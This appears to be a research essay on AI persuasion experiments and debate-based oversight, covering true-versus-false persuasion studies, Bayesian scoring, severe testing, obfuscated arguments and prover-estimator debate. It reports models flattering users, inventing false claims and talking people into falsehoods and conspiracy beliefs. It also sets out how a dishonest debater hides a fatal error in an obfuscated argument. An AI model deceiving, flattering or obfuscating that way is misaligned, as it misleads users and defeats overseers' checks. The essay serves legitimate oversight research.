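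In the third experiment, some participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint, labelled as coming from an AI assistant, that gave an answer without reasons. Among people who never learned the correct answers, true hints changed minds 25% of the time and false hints 32%. For conversations, the figures were 81% and 48%. The true answers therefore seem to have won because of something in the discussion, not just because they sounded more plausible.

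This is somewhat uncertain, because each assistant was either always right or always wrong, so people may have been responding to what they had seen of it earlier. In the first conversations of that experiment, the success rates were 65% and 59%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was much larger in the first conversations of the second experiment, at 88% and 54%.

Across all the experiments, models conceded in 8% of conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they had to defend a true one. Only 12 of the 677 conversations included a concession. Excluding those 12 left the overall truth advantage just short of statistical significance but slightly strengthened the effect of confidence, so concessions don't explain why confident people did better.

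In the fourth experiment, human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The gap was 32 points for humans and 15 for GPT-5, but the difference between these gaps was not statistically significant. GPT-5's smaller gap might mean that truth matters less as arguers become more skilled, as Khan and colleagues found in consultancies. It might also arise because the human arguers did worst with false answers they had not chosen themselves.

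The models' arguments did contain clues to which answers were true. Models used mathematics and general principles more often when defending true answers, and made false statements in 94% of conversations when defending false ones. But flattery was the feature most strongly associated with success. With other features held constant, the odds of persuading someone were about 1.8 times as high when the model flattered them. Jones and colleagues did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success, but it is another method that works for either side.

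### What feedback changes

In the first experiment, participants were told the correct answers as they went. In the fifth and last conversation, they accepted the assistant's answer 95% of the time if its four earlier answers had all been right, 80% if half had been right, and 61% if all had been wrong. In the second experiment, participants received no feedback, and the rates were almost the same regardless of the assistant's earlier accuracy, at 90%, 88% and 89%.

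Feedback taught people which assistant to trust, but this could work against them when a previously reliable assistant argued for something false. In the third experiment, the assistant always tried in the last conversation to talk people out of a correct answer that they were very sure of. An assistant that had been right four times succeeded with 67% of those who had received feedback, but only 38% of those who had not. For an assistant that had always been wrong, the figures were 21% and 48%.

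In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants without feedback rejected many false answers but did not become more suspicious of the assistant. In the study by Liu and colleagues, however, people agreed with Claude less often as the quiz went on. The decline came mainly on questions where Claude argued for a wrong answer, with agreement falling by about 1.6 points per question. After Claude had argued against an answer that people confidently knew to be right, they agreed with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. One possible reason the two studies differ is that Liu and colleagues paid participants for correct answers, while Jones and colleagues did not.

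### Persuading with large amounts of information

If false arguments often work as well as true ones, something other than truth must make models persuasive. To find out what, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several groups of people, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The topics were British policy questions without correct answers, such as whether to keep the monarchy, so the experiments could not measure whether arguments for true conclusions are more persuasive.

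The models moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In a second experiment, the researchers slowed the models down and limited their messages to roughly the length of the debaters' messages. The models then did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

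The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of people and models, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Participants also rated the restricted models' arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. This is good evidence that quantity matters, but the limits changed length, speed and the number of claims at once. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

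A checkable claim can be false, and the listener may not check it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. If people respond to the number of apparent facts and can't look them up during the conversation, an arguer who invents facts can do about as well as one who knows them. That would explain how Gemini raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16 points when 89% of its claims were false.

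### Why the results differ

People's starting beliefs probably explain most of the disagreement between these experiments. In the combined data from Jones and colleagues, models succeeded with 82% of true answers and 60% of false ones in people's first conversations, which were about questions they had answered confidently. In the last conversations, many of which were about questions people were least sure of, the figures were 81% and 78%. Either set alone would have shown a very different result, a substantial truth advantage in the first and almost none in the last. The conspiracy experiments included only undecided people, so their nearly equal averages are to be expected.

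The subject seems to matter less than one might think. When people had little confidence in their answers, Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage even on probability puzzles, which people can work through during a conversation, unlike a claim about what a witness saw in Dallas in 1963. It apparently isn't enough that an argument can be checked if the listener doesn't know where to start.

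In the conspiracy experiments, withdrawing permission to lie removed much of the false side's effect but none of the true side's. Results from arguers who were allowed to lie are therefore more relevant to a chatbot whose operator wants to deceive people than to one that tries to be accurate.

The result can also depend on the outcome measure, since a count of changed answers treats a shift from 51% to 49% as a complete success. Counting only large changes, or counting posts, would have given the true side a clear win in the conspiracy experiments. The results for unsure people are probably the most relevant to how chatbots affect their users, because people mostly ask about things they don't already know. Even in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants were at least 90% confident in only about a fifth of their answers.

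## When a counterintuitive truth fails the test

A both-sides test can give a sound argument a bad score when its conclusion is counterintuitive. Evaluators find such a conclusion improbable before they hear the case for it, so the arguer has to work hard to persuade them of the truth but hardly at all to persuade them of the falsehood. The falsehood may then win even if the case for the truth was much better. A tester who takes that result at face value will reject some of the arguments from which evaluators could learn the most.

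### The Monty Hall problem

In 1990 Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist for the American magazine *Parade*, answered a reader's question about a game show. A contestant chooses one of three doors. One hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two doors to reveal a goat, then lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Vos Savant said the contestant should switch, because the remaining door has a two-thirds chance of hiding the car.

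About 10,000 readers wrote to the magazine, nearly 1,000 of them with PhDs, and most said she was wrong. She reported in a follow-up answer, reproduced in *Marilyn is tricked by a game show host*, that 92% of letters from the public and 65% of letters from universities disagreed with her. These figures probably overstate the disagreement, since people who agree with a columnist have less reason to write. But most people do get the problem wrong. When researchers gave it to 228 people, only 13% switched doors. The mathematician Paul Erdős rejected the answer until he saw a computer simulation.

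Suppose the contestant picks door 1. One third of the time the car is there, and she wins by staying. The rest of the time it is behind door 2 or door 3. The host never opens the door with the car, so whichever of those two he leaves closed must hide it, and she wins by switching. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If the car is behind door 1, the host opens door 3 half the time, because he chooses at random between doors 2 and 3. If it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. He is therefore twice as likely to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, so once he opens it, the car is twice as likely to be behind door 2 as behind door 1.

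The case for the wrong answer takes one sentence: two doors remain and one hides the car, so the chances are equal. That reasoning would be correct if the host had opened one of the other doors at random and happened to reveal a goat. To see why it fails here, an evaluator has to realise that the host's knowledge matters, and someone defending the false answer has no reason to mention that knowledge.

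Some of vos Savant's critics had a better objection. *Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited* points out that the usual wording does not say the host must always reveal a goat. If he offered a switch only to contestants who had picked the car, switching would always lose. Tierney's *Behind Monty Hall's Doors* put the dispute on the front page of the New York Times in 1991. *The Monty Hall Controversy* quotes an interview from the same day's paper in which Hall, the show's original host, agreed with vos Savant but added the condition that the host must open a door and offer a switch every time. According to vos Savant, almost all her correspondents had understood the rules as she did, so the missing rule explains little of the opposition. A tester should still state every rule, because otherwise an evaluator may have good reason to reject the supposedly true answer.

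### Final belief and change in belief

Suppose an evaluator initially gives the true answer a probability of 0.1 and the false answer 0.9. A good argument for the true answer raises its probability to 0.5. A second evaluator with the same initial beliefs reads an argument for the false answer, which raises that answer's probability to 0.95.

| Answer defended | Before | After | Change in log-odds |
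|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| False | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The persuasion gap in probabilities is 0.5 − 0.95, or −0.45. The agent score difference is log 0.5 − log 0.95, or −0.64. Both are negative because the arguer did better with the falsehood.

The last column shows the opposite. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), and by Bayes' rule, evidence adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the log-odds. The true argument raised the first evaluator's log-odds from log(1/9), which is −2.2, to log 1, which is 0. The false one raised the second evaluator's from log 9 to log 19, an increase of 0.75. If both evaluators were rational, the true argument had a likelihood ratio of 9 and the false one had a ratio of only 2.1.

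Final beliefs are the better guide to what people will do. If one evaluator heard both arguments and they were independent, her odds on the truth would be 1/9 × 9 ÷ 2.1, or about 9 to 19. That is a probability of 32%, so she would still choose the false answer. Changes in belief are better for comparing the arguments, because they remove the false answer's initial advantage.

Measuring change can give an unfair advantage to whichever answer starts lower. Suppose an evaluator moves to 50% whenever an argument is too hard for her to follow. If she starts at 10% on a counterintuitive truth, she will move to 50%, and the tester will credit the argument with a log-odds gain of 2.2. She would move just as far for a falsehood she initially found equally improbable.

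The tester can check for this by including false claims that evaluators find just as improbable as the true ones. If truths that start at a probability of 0.1 rise to 0.5 on average, while falsehoods that start at 0.1 rise to only 0.2, then the truths have both the higher final probability and the larger increase. Including such falsehoods also makes the test more realistic. If an evaluator's probabilities are accurate, nine out of ten claims she rates at 0.1 are false, so she is right to be hard to convince. A test of only surprising truths would make her look too stubborn.

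Log-odds also exaggerate small differences near certainty. A move from 99% to 99.9% counts as an increase of 2.3, slightly more than a move from 10% to 50%, although few people can report their confidence that precisely. The tester can treat every answer above 99% as 99%, but then someone who starts at 99% can't show any increase. A rise from 0.1% to 1% also counts as 2.3, yet it leaves the evaluator almost certain that the true conclusion is false.

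### When surprising truths win

People can accept a counterintuitive answer after reading a single argument. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave 42 students in Paris three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5. The students then read an argument from an earlier participant. They switched to the right answer in 18 of the 40 cases where the argument contradicted a wrong answer, and never switched in the 35 cases where it contradicted a right one.

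A second experiment used a harder problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her. Most people say the question can't be answered because they don't know whether Linda is married.

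Of the 185 people whose answers Trouche and colleagues analysed, 166 began with the usual wrong answer and 19 with the right one. An argument for the right answer changed the minds of 65 of the 166, and 62 of those 65 could then explain it correctly. An argument for the wrong answer changed none of the 19.

The truth would have failed a test based on final beliefs, though. Assuming that nobody abandons an answer after hearing a case for it, 84 of the 185 people (45%) would have ended up believing the truth if all of them had heard the case for it. If all had heard the case for the falsehood, 166 (90%) would have ended up believing the falsehood. The persuasion gap would have been −44 percentage points, even though the case for the truth converted 39% of its opponents and the case for the falsehood converted nobody.

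One control experiment changed the question, and with it the correct answer, but kept the arguments the same. The new question was whether a married person was looking at another married person, which can't be determined. Participants read the earlier arguments for both answers, and only 1 of the 26 who had answered correctly changed her mind. With the original question, 21 of 50 people had switched from the wrong answer to the right one after reading the same arguments. People had therefore responded to the logic and not just to the wording. But this was an easy test of their resistance to falsehood, because the argument for "yes" had been written for a different question, and someone trying to deceive them would have written a better one.

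People who were more confident in a wrong answer were no less likely to switch. The more confident half switched 42% of the time, compared with 36% for the less confident half, a difference that could be due to chance.

Discussion was better than a single argument at leading people to the right answer. Trouche and colleagues had students solve the problem alone and then in groups of three to five. The proportion with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%, and all 11 groups that included someone with the right answer adopted it. In five of these groups, one person with the right answer convinced several others who had agreed on a wrong one.

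When groups of ten-year-olds discussed a problem about a stamp collector's trades, the correct answer won in 8 of the 13 groups in which someone knew it, compared with 14 of 15 for two other problems. Confident children with the wrong answer often prevailed. Trouche and colleagues also describe earlier research on probability problems in which arguments for the standard answer were no more convincing than arguments against it. They suggest that people can't recognise a good argument if it depends on concepts they lack, and that nobody should expect untrained people to discover Bayes' theorem during a conversation. The Monty Hall problem is probably difficult for a similar reason.

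### How surprising truths spread

In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) investigated whether people who accept a surprising truth can convince others. They divided 226 students into 12 groups and gave them the bat-and-ball and Linda problems. Students in half the groups could talk to their neighbours, while the rest could only look at their neighbours' answers. The right answer spread quickly through groups that talked, even when only 2 of 14 or 3 of 24 students had it at first. Seeing other people's answers did not speed up its spread. In one talking group, nobody had the right answer at first, and the group never reached it.

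The researchers also passed written arguments about Linda along chains of eight people. Each person read an argument written by someone the previous argument had convinced. The arguments were as convincing at the end as at the beginning, because people rebuilt the reasoning instead of repeating the words. Some people received only a fragment, such as a remark that Linda's marital status did not matter. Fragments convinced 22% of people who had been wrong, while full arguments convinced 50%. But 18 of the 26 people convinced by a fragment then wrote out the full argument. The chains don't show how the belief would spread naturally, because the researchers chose a complete and correct argument at every step.

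Other people's opinions had much less influence than arguments. When Claidière and colleagues told participants that 45 out of 50 people had given the right answer, nobody who was wrong switched. When the experimenters simply said which answer was correct, 39% switched, and adding an argument raised this to 78%. Only 7 of the 22 people who had accepted the experimenters' word could give a correct argument, and none mentioned that the experimenters had told them the answer.

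Later experiments with people in the United States and Japan examined truths that people accept on trust. Participants judged which of two squiggly lines was longer, and most got the last pair wrong. They had seen other participants' answers throughout and knew how reliable those answers were. In most conditions, the majority of those who had been wrong then switched to the others' correct answer. But when they had to persuade the next person, most did not mention the people they had relied on. Among Americans who had seen several people agree, however, 57% did mention them. Some participants instead described features of the lines that supposedly showed which was longer, although they had first judged the other line to be longer.

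Even a good description of the others' track record convinced fewer people than seeing it directly. The odds of changing someone's mind were 65% lower in the United States and 92% lower in Japan. An evaluator who correctly trusts an AI system because of its record may therefore defend its answer badly to someone else. If a tester judges the answer by the evaluator's explanation, a true answer that the evaluator had good reason to accept may look like a mistake.

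### When the truth takes longer to explain

In the Linda problem, two short steps prove the right answer. Other truths depend on many facts, and a debate may end before the honest side can present them all. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses this problem with a simple mathematical model. In the model, debaters take turns revealing facts to a judge, who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. They cannot gain by lying about a fact, because the judge could check it and penalise them.

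Suppose the question is whether all ten safety systems on an aircraft work, and the judge thinks each has an independent 50% chance of working. They all work, but she initially gives that answer a probability of 1 in 1,024. The honest debater has to show her that every system works. After five, her probability is 3%, after eight it is 25%, and after nine it is only 50%. The opponent doesn't have to reveal anything relevant.

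If the debate stops after eight systems, the honest side loses, even though it has raised the judge's log-odds by 5.8. Kovařík and Carey prove that optimal debaters will give the true answer if each side has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts. If they have even one turn fewer, the result can be as wrong as possible.

The opponent can also waste the honest debater's turns. In the aircraft example, it might point out a warning light, and the honest debater would have to use a turn to show that the light itself was faulty. In the model, a single objection can take several turns to answer.

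A limit on turns can also favour the side whose evidence comes in larger pieces. Suppose the truth has 20 independent facts in its favour, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the falsehood has three, each with a ratio of 4. If each side gets three turns, with one fact per turn, a judge who starts at 50% ends up giving the truth a probability of 5%. If she hears everything, she gives it 98%. Kovařík and Carey show that the error in her log-odds is the difference between the amounts of evidence the two sides did not have time to present.

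They suggest that if changing who speaks last makes a large difference to the outcome, the debate is probably far from reliable. This can be checked without knowing the answer, but it won't catch every failure, because the aircraft debate can go wrong in either order. Their model also leaves out an important advantage of real debates, where a debater can make a broad claim and let the opponent choose which part to challenge, as in the debate about prime numbers.

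### When people expect the AI to be right

An AI's answer can give evaluators a strong prior belief. If they know the system is usually right, the surprising truth may be that it is wrong this time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Confirmation bias*, using difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

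In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with help from an older OpenAI model that was right on three of them when asked directly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them defer to the model less, and their log-odds moved towards its answer by 1.07 instead of 1.60. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Across both groups, participants were right 71% of the time, less often than the model alone.

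The second experiment gave people more time. In it, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, of which 75% were correct, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Half of the freelancers also received questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answers, but they were no more accurate than the others (73% compared with 74%).

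Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants gained confidence in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. In the Lojban questions, for example, someone might correctly verify most of a translation but miss the one word that made it wrong. Poor checking questions may also have contributed, since experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answers were right 73% of the time, and two of them did better than all 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few to show that hiding the AI's answer helps, but a tester could easily ask evaluators to do some research before they see it.

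### Remedies and their costs

Breaking an argument into smaller steps can help if each step is easy to accept. For Monty Hall, an evaluator can go through the three possible positions of the car and count how often switching wins. She can also play the game many times with cards, which avoids the need for an argument. But checking each step takes time, and an evaluator may reject a true one by mistake. If she accepts each true step 97% of the time and her mistakes are independent, she will accept a correct 20-step proof only 54% of the time. A dishonest arguer can also hide an error in a long chain of steps, where it is very hard to find. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

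Longer exchanges let people raise objections and hear replies, and can bring in more arguments. Claidière and colleagues simulated a population in which 10% of people find the right answer alone and a correct argument convinces half of the others who hear one. The share who are right settles at about 18% if everyone hears one argument from the previous generation, and at around half if everyone hears three. But the simulation assumes that wrong arguments never convince anyone who is right, which is unsafe to assume when a skilled AI is arguing. An opponent can also use the extra time to raise more objections. The tester should allow as many turns as the side that is harder to argue needs, and give both sides the same limit so that the limit does not reveal which answer is true.

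Teaching evaluators the relevant concepts first may help with problems like Monty Hall, where the right argument depends on an unfamiliar idea. In the experiment with ten-year-olds, an adult explained one problem to each class. Afterwards, 55% to 57% of the children solved a new version of that problem, compared with 23% to 39% for problems they had only discussed in groups. The difference came largely from groups in which nobody knew the answer. Children who had come across the right answer in their group did about as well as those who had heard the adult's explanation.

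Teaching takes time, and a biased lesson can decide the result in advance. An arguer that chooses the lesson can teach a rule that favours its own answer, so someone else should write the lesson, preferably without knowing which answer the arguer will defend.

The tester can then use new problems to check what evaluators learned, including one in which the lesson leads to a different answer. After the adult groups discussed the problem about Linda, Trouche and colleagues gave each student two new problems, one with the answer "yes" and one whose answer could not be determined. A student who had learned only to say "yes" would fail the second. Of the 55 students whose groups had reached the right answer, 31 solved both.

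## Testing an argument against a critic

The critic in a rebuttal test has limited skill, time and information, so an argument can survive because it is sound or because the critic missed an error. Survival is stronger evidence that the argument is sound when the critic was more likely to find any error it contained.

### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) sets two conditions for evidence. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and if the hypothesis were false, it would very probably have done worse on the test. The second condition resembles sensitivity, but it applies to a test instead of a belief. Mayo adds that sincerely trying to find flaws is not enough. A critic who knows nothing about lattices can spend a week attacking HAWK and still have almost no chance of spotting a mistake.

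Mayo's *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* describes clinical trials that Duke University ran from 2007 to 2010 using a statistical model meant to predict which chemotherapy would suit each cancer patient. Researchers usually check such a model on data they did not use to build it. The Duke team had removed more than half of the original samples and kept those that fitted best, so the model was almost certain to pass. When two researchers at another cancer centre separated the data for building the model from the data for checking it, its predictions were no better than chance. One of the developers replied that the two researchers had not used his method. A rebuttal test can fail in the same way if the arguer picks the critic or decides which objections count.

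A claim can be probable without being well tested. Before about 2012, physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed, but they had not yet tested the idea well. Mayo assesses how well tested a claim is and generally does not assign probabilities to hypotheses. But an evaluator who has to decide whether to act needs a probability, and can get one by combining the critic's error rates with her own prior.

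### What survival is worth

An argument is flawed if it contains an error that undermines its conclusion, and sound otherwise. Suppose that 100 of 200 arguments are sound, and that a critic catches 60% of the flawed ones but also wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. Then 90 sound arguments and 40 flawed ones survive, so a surviving argument has a 69% chance (90 in 130) of being sound.

If d is the share of flawed arguments the critic catches and f is the share of sound ones it wrongly defeats, then

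odds after survival = odds before × (1 − f)/(1 − d).

Here the multiplier is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. If one argument in ten had been sound to begin with, surviving the critic would have raised the probability that an argument was sound to only 20%.

| Critics | Sound arguments that survive | Flawed arguments that survive | Chance that a survivor is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 90% | 40% | 69% |
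| Five independent critics | 59% | 1% | 98% |
| Five critics with the same blind spot | 90% | 35% | 72% |
| One critic who catches only 5% of flawed arguments | 90% | 95% | 49% |

Surviving five independent critics is very strong evidence that an argument is sound, but together the critics wrongly defeat 41% of sound arguments. The third row assumes that each critic still misses 40% of flawed arguments, that 35% of flawed arguments contain a flaw none of the five can detect, and that all five wrongly defeat the same sound arguments. If the critics instead made unfounded objections independently, fewer sound arguments would survive, and the chance that a survivor is sound would fall to 63%, lower than with one critic. Shared errors cause the same problem in panels of evaluators.

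In the last row, surviving the critic is slight evidence against an argument, because the critic defeats sound arguments more often than flawed ones. This could happen if the critic objects to whatever sounds odd and the arguer has made its errors sound normal.

A tester who wants survival to be stronger evidence that an argument is sound should improve the critic's detection of flawed arguments. Catching 95% of them would raise the share of surviving arguments that are sound from 69% to 95%, whereas eliminating false objections would raise it to only 71%. A defeat by the original critic is already informative, since only 14% of the arguments it defeats are sound. But a defeated argument may still have a true conclusion, which someone else could defend better.

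The tester also has to count attempts. Suppose an arguer may submit three different arguments for a conclusion, and the critic has an independent chance of catching a flaw in each. If all three are flawed, at least one will get through 78% of the time. If flawed and sound cases were equally common at first, the chance that a surviving case is sound falls to 56%, so someone who sees only the surviving argument will overestimate its worth.

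To estimate d and f, a tester can give the critic a mix of sound arguments and arguments with planted errors. This test may overestimate the critic, since an arguer trying to deceive will prefer errors that critics miss. Correcting beliefs in conspiracy theories was even easier, because the correcting model had information about which side was allowed to lie.

If the critic defends a rival answer, the two answers may not cover all the possibilities. Mayo discusses an example in which seeing one white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, and so favours the rival claim that 90% are white. But the sighting hardly tests whether the figure is 90%, 30% or something else. In the same way, one side will win a debate even if both answers are wrong.

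### Arguments that hide their errors

During the debates about physics puzzles, the researchers at OpenAI closed several loopholes. To stop dishonest debaters from dodging questions, they made each side state explicit claims and chose one disputed claim as the subject of the next round. They also let the opponent question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement, so that debaters could not change the meaning of a word halfway through. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a later problem that the researchers could not fix, which was that dishonest debaters could often build obfuscated arguments, in which a fatal error is very hard to locate.

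Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater says it is not prime and cites a test that shows this without finding the factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of those last two claims is false, but the honest debater cannot say which without learning something about the factors, and finding them is much harder than running the test. In the earlier example about counting primes, Bob could always point to the false count because he could count the primes himself.

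Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would work. The honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so nobody should expect a critic to find the error, whereas a mistake in the proof behind the primality test would be much easier to find. The honest debater is then appealing to severity, which fails when they cannot convince the evaluator that a critic would have found an error if there had been one.

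A little logic shows how to hide an error as deeply as one likes. Logicians count "if X, then Y" as false only when X is true and Y is false. To defend a false claim G, choose a claim B that is about as likely to be true as false, and assert two things:

1. If B, then G.
2. If the first statement is true, then G.

Together, the two statements imply G. If B is true, the first statement is false. If B is false, the first statement is true and the second is false. Exactly one is false in either case, but someone who is unsure about B can't tell which. The arguer can then defend each statement by splitting it in the same way with a new claim. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 statements, one of them false. A critic who checks 20 at random will find the false one about 2% of the time.

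For the less exact version in ordinary language, Barnes and Christiano recommend that the arguer choose a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right, would have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer were wrong, and sounds like something an honest debater would say. The arguer defends the subclaim, says it implies the answer, and repeats the procedure.

A critic may know that an argument's conclusion is wrong without knowing where the error is. For example, an expert often knows the answer to a physics puzzle through a shortcut that experience has taught her to trust. A long argument for a wrong answer may not use that shortcut, so she can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong and that at least one must be.

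The evaluator cannot simply reject long arguments, because honest ones are long too. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments and already had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written down. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the evaluator often had to be at least 99% confident about a detail of physics, which is probably too much to ask of a layperson.

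As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. But they did not systematically test whether other experts could find the errors, so their work does not show how often a fresh critic would fail. They concluded that people can rely on debaters only when an argument is small enough that a random search would find a flaw, or robust enough that it is wrong only if it contains many flaws.

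### Debating without having to find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the second kind. In its protocol, which first appeared in 2025, a prover, Alice, makes the argument, and an estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely its parts are to be true. They play for points, and whatever one gains the other loses.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small initial reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's probability favours her answer.
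2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the claim. If it differs from his earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
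4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 on it for higher stakes.
5. At the end, a human judges the last claim directly, and the points depend on how far Bob's probability was from that verdict.

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with five subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has an 80% chance of being true, which is consistent with his initial rejection of her answer. If Alice now picks a subclaim at random and says that 80% is too low, she gains 0.2 times the stake in four cases out of five and loses 0.8 times the stake in the fifth, so on average she gains nothing. Earlier forms of debate required Bob to name the false subclaim, but here Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong. She can't, because she doesn't know which subclaim is false either.

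Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review. A reviewer who cannot find a bug may still have a good idea of where bugs are likely, and can ask for tests of those parts of the code.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has one part for honest provers and one for dishonest ones. If an honest Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, however powerful. Here d is the number of levels in the argument, and ρ measures how unstable it may be.

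The second part applies to every strategy Alice might use, including obfuscation. For each strategy, there is a Bob with not too much more computing power than Alice who can hold her average reward to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here c is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. An Alice who answers 70% of questions correctly can therefore earn little more than 70% of what an honest Alice is guaranteed. If training finds the best strategies for both players, and the questions have stable arguments that Alice can follow, she will answer nearly all of them correctly.

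The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so Alice can still win a particular debate with a false answer. The theorem also proves only that a good Bob exists, not that ordinary training would find him, because the proof constructs him using the true answers, which nobody has in practice. The computation Bob needs grows by a factor of more than eight with each additional subclaim in a step, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

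### Stability

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, suppose each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors tend to occur together. The 2025 version of the theorem contained a mistake because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors found and corrected it.

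For example, suppose that 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority do. At least 100 of the 400 would have to be wrong to overturn her claim. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number of errors among the 400 is four, so the chance of 100 or more is at most 4%, and her argument is stable with ρ = 4.

A proof with 600 necessary steps almost certainly contains an error if each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. Even if the proof is correct, a dishonest Bob can reject it by claiming that exactly one step is wrong and that each step has a 1 in 600 chance of being the one. His estimate for each step is then off by less than 0.2 percentage points, so Alice can earn almost nothing by correcting it. Bob used the same strategy to protect himself from the obfuscated argument, and the protocol cannot distinguish that argument from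 a correct proof of this kind.

The protocol therefore tends to reject unstable arguments, whether or not they are correct. The limit on what a dishonest Alice can earn does not depend on stability, so instability may lead the protocol to reject true claims but not to accept more false ones. A defeat in this kind of debate is weak evidence against a claim that depends on a long chain of exact reasoning.

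Alice needs only one stable way of arguing for her answer, and for many empirical questions she can probably find one. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking the exact parts with a proof-checking program such as Lean and debating the rest. Training on even stable arguments can take many debates. The number needed to see a useful difference in reward grows roughly as ρ^d, which for five levels is about 1,000 when ρ = 4 and 100,000 when ρ = 10.

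### When a critic helps a weaker evaluator

The experiment by Elasky and colleagues shows when a simpler kind of critic is useful. Models defended their own solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The solver and the critic were copies of the same strong model, and each wrote two rounds of arguments. A weaker model judged the solution after reading both sides or, for comparison, only the solver's arguments.

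The gains below are in points on a 100-point score that weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally. The last column shows the share of correct debate verdicts in which the evaluator had worked through the problem itself.

| Solver and critic | Evaluator | Gain from adding the critic | Evaluator checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% |
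| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic lowered the evaluator's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed its rejection rate for right ones. With simpler instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points.

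Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only if it was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the evaluator was on its own. In the two unsuccessful pairings, critic and evaluator were about equally good at this. The critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone was not enough.

The evaluator also had to treat the critic's objections as claims to check. When gpt-oss-20B saw only the solver's argument, it checked the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic present, it did so in only 16% to 31% and mostly summarised what the two sides had said. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule, but a tester can measure both conditions with little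 effort before relying on a critic.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Leaving out the later replies changed at most 6% of verdicts in the successful pairings. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second model that defended its own solution did not produce the same benefit, so extra computation does not explain the improvement. For problems like these, a tester can probably save money by asking for just one independent critique. When the truth is counterintuitive, though, an evaluator may still need to hear the reply to that critique.

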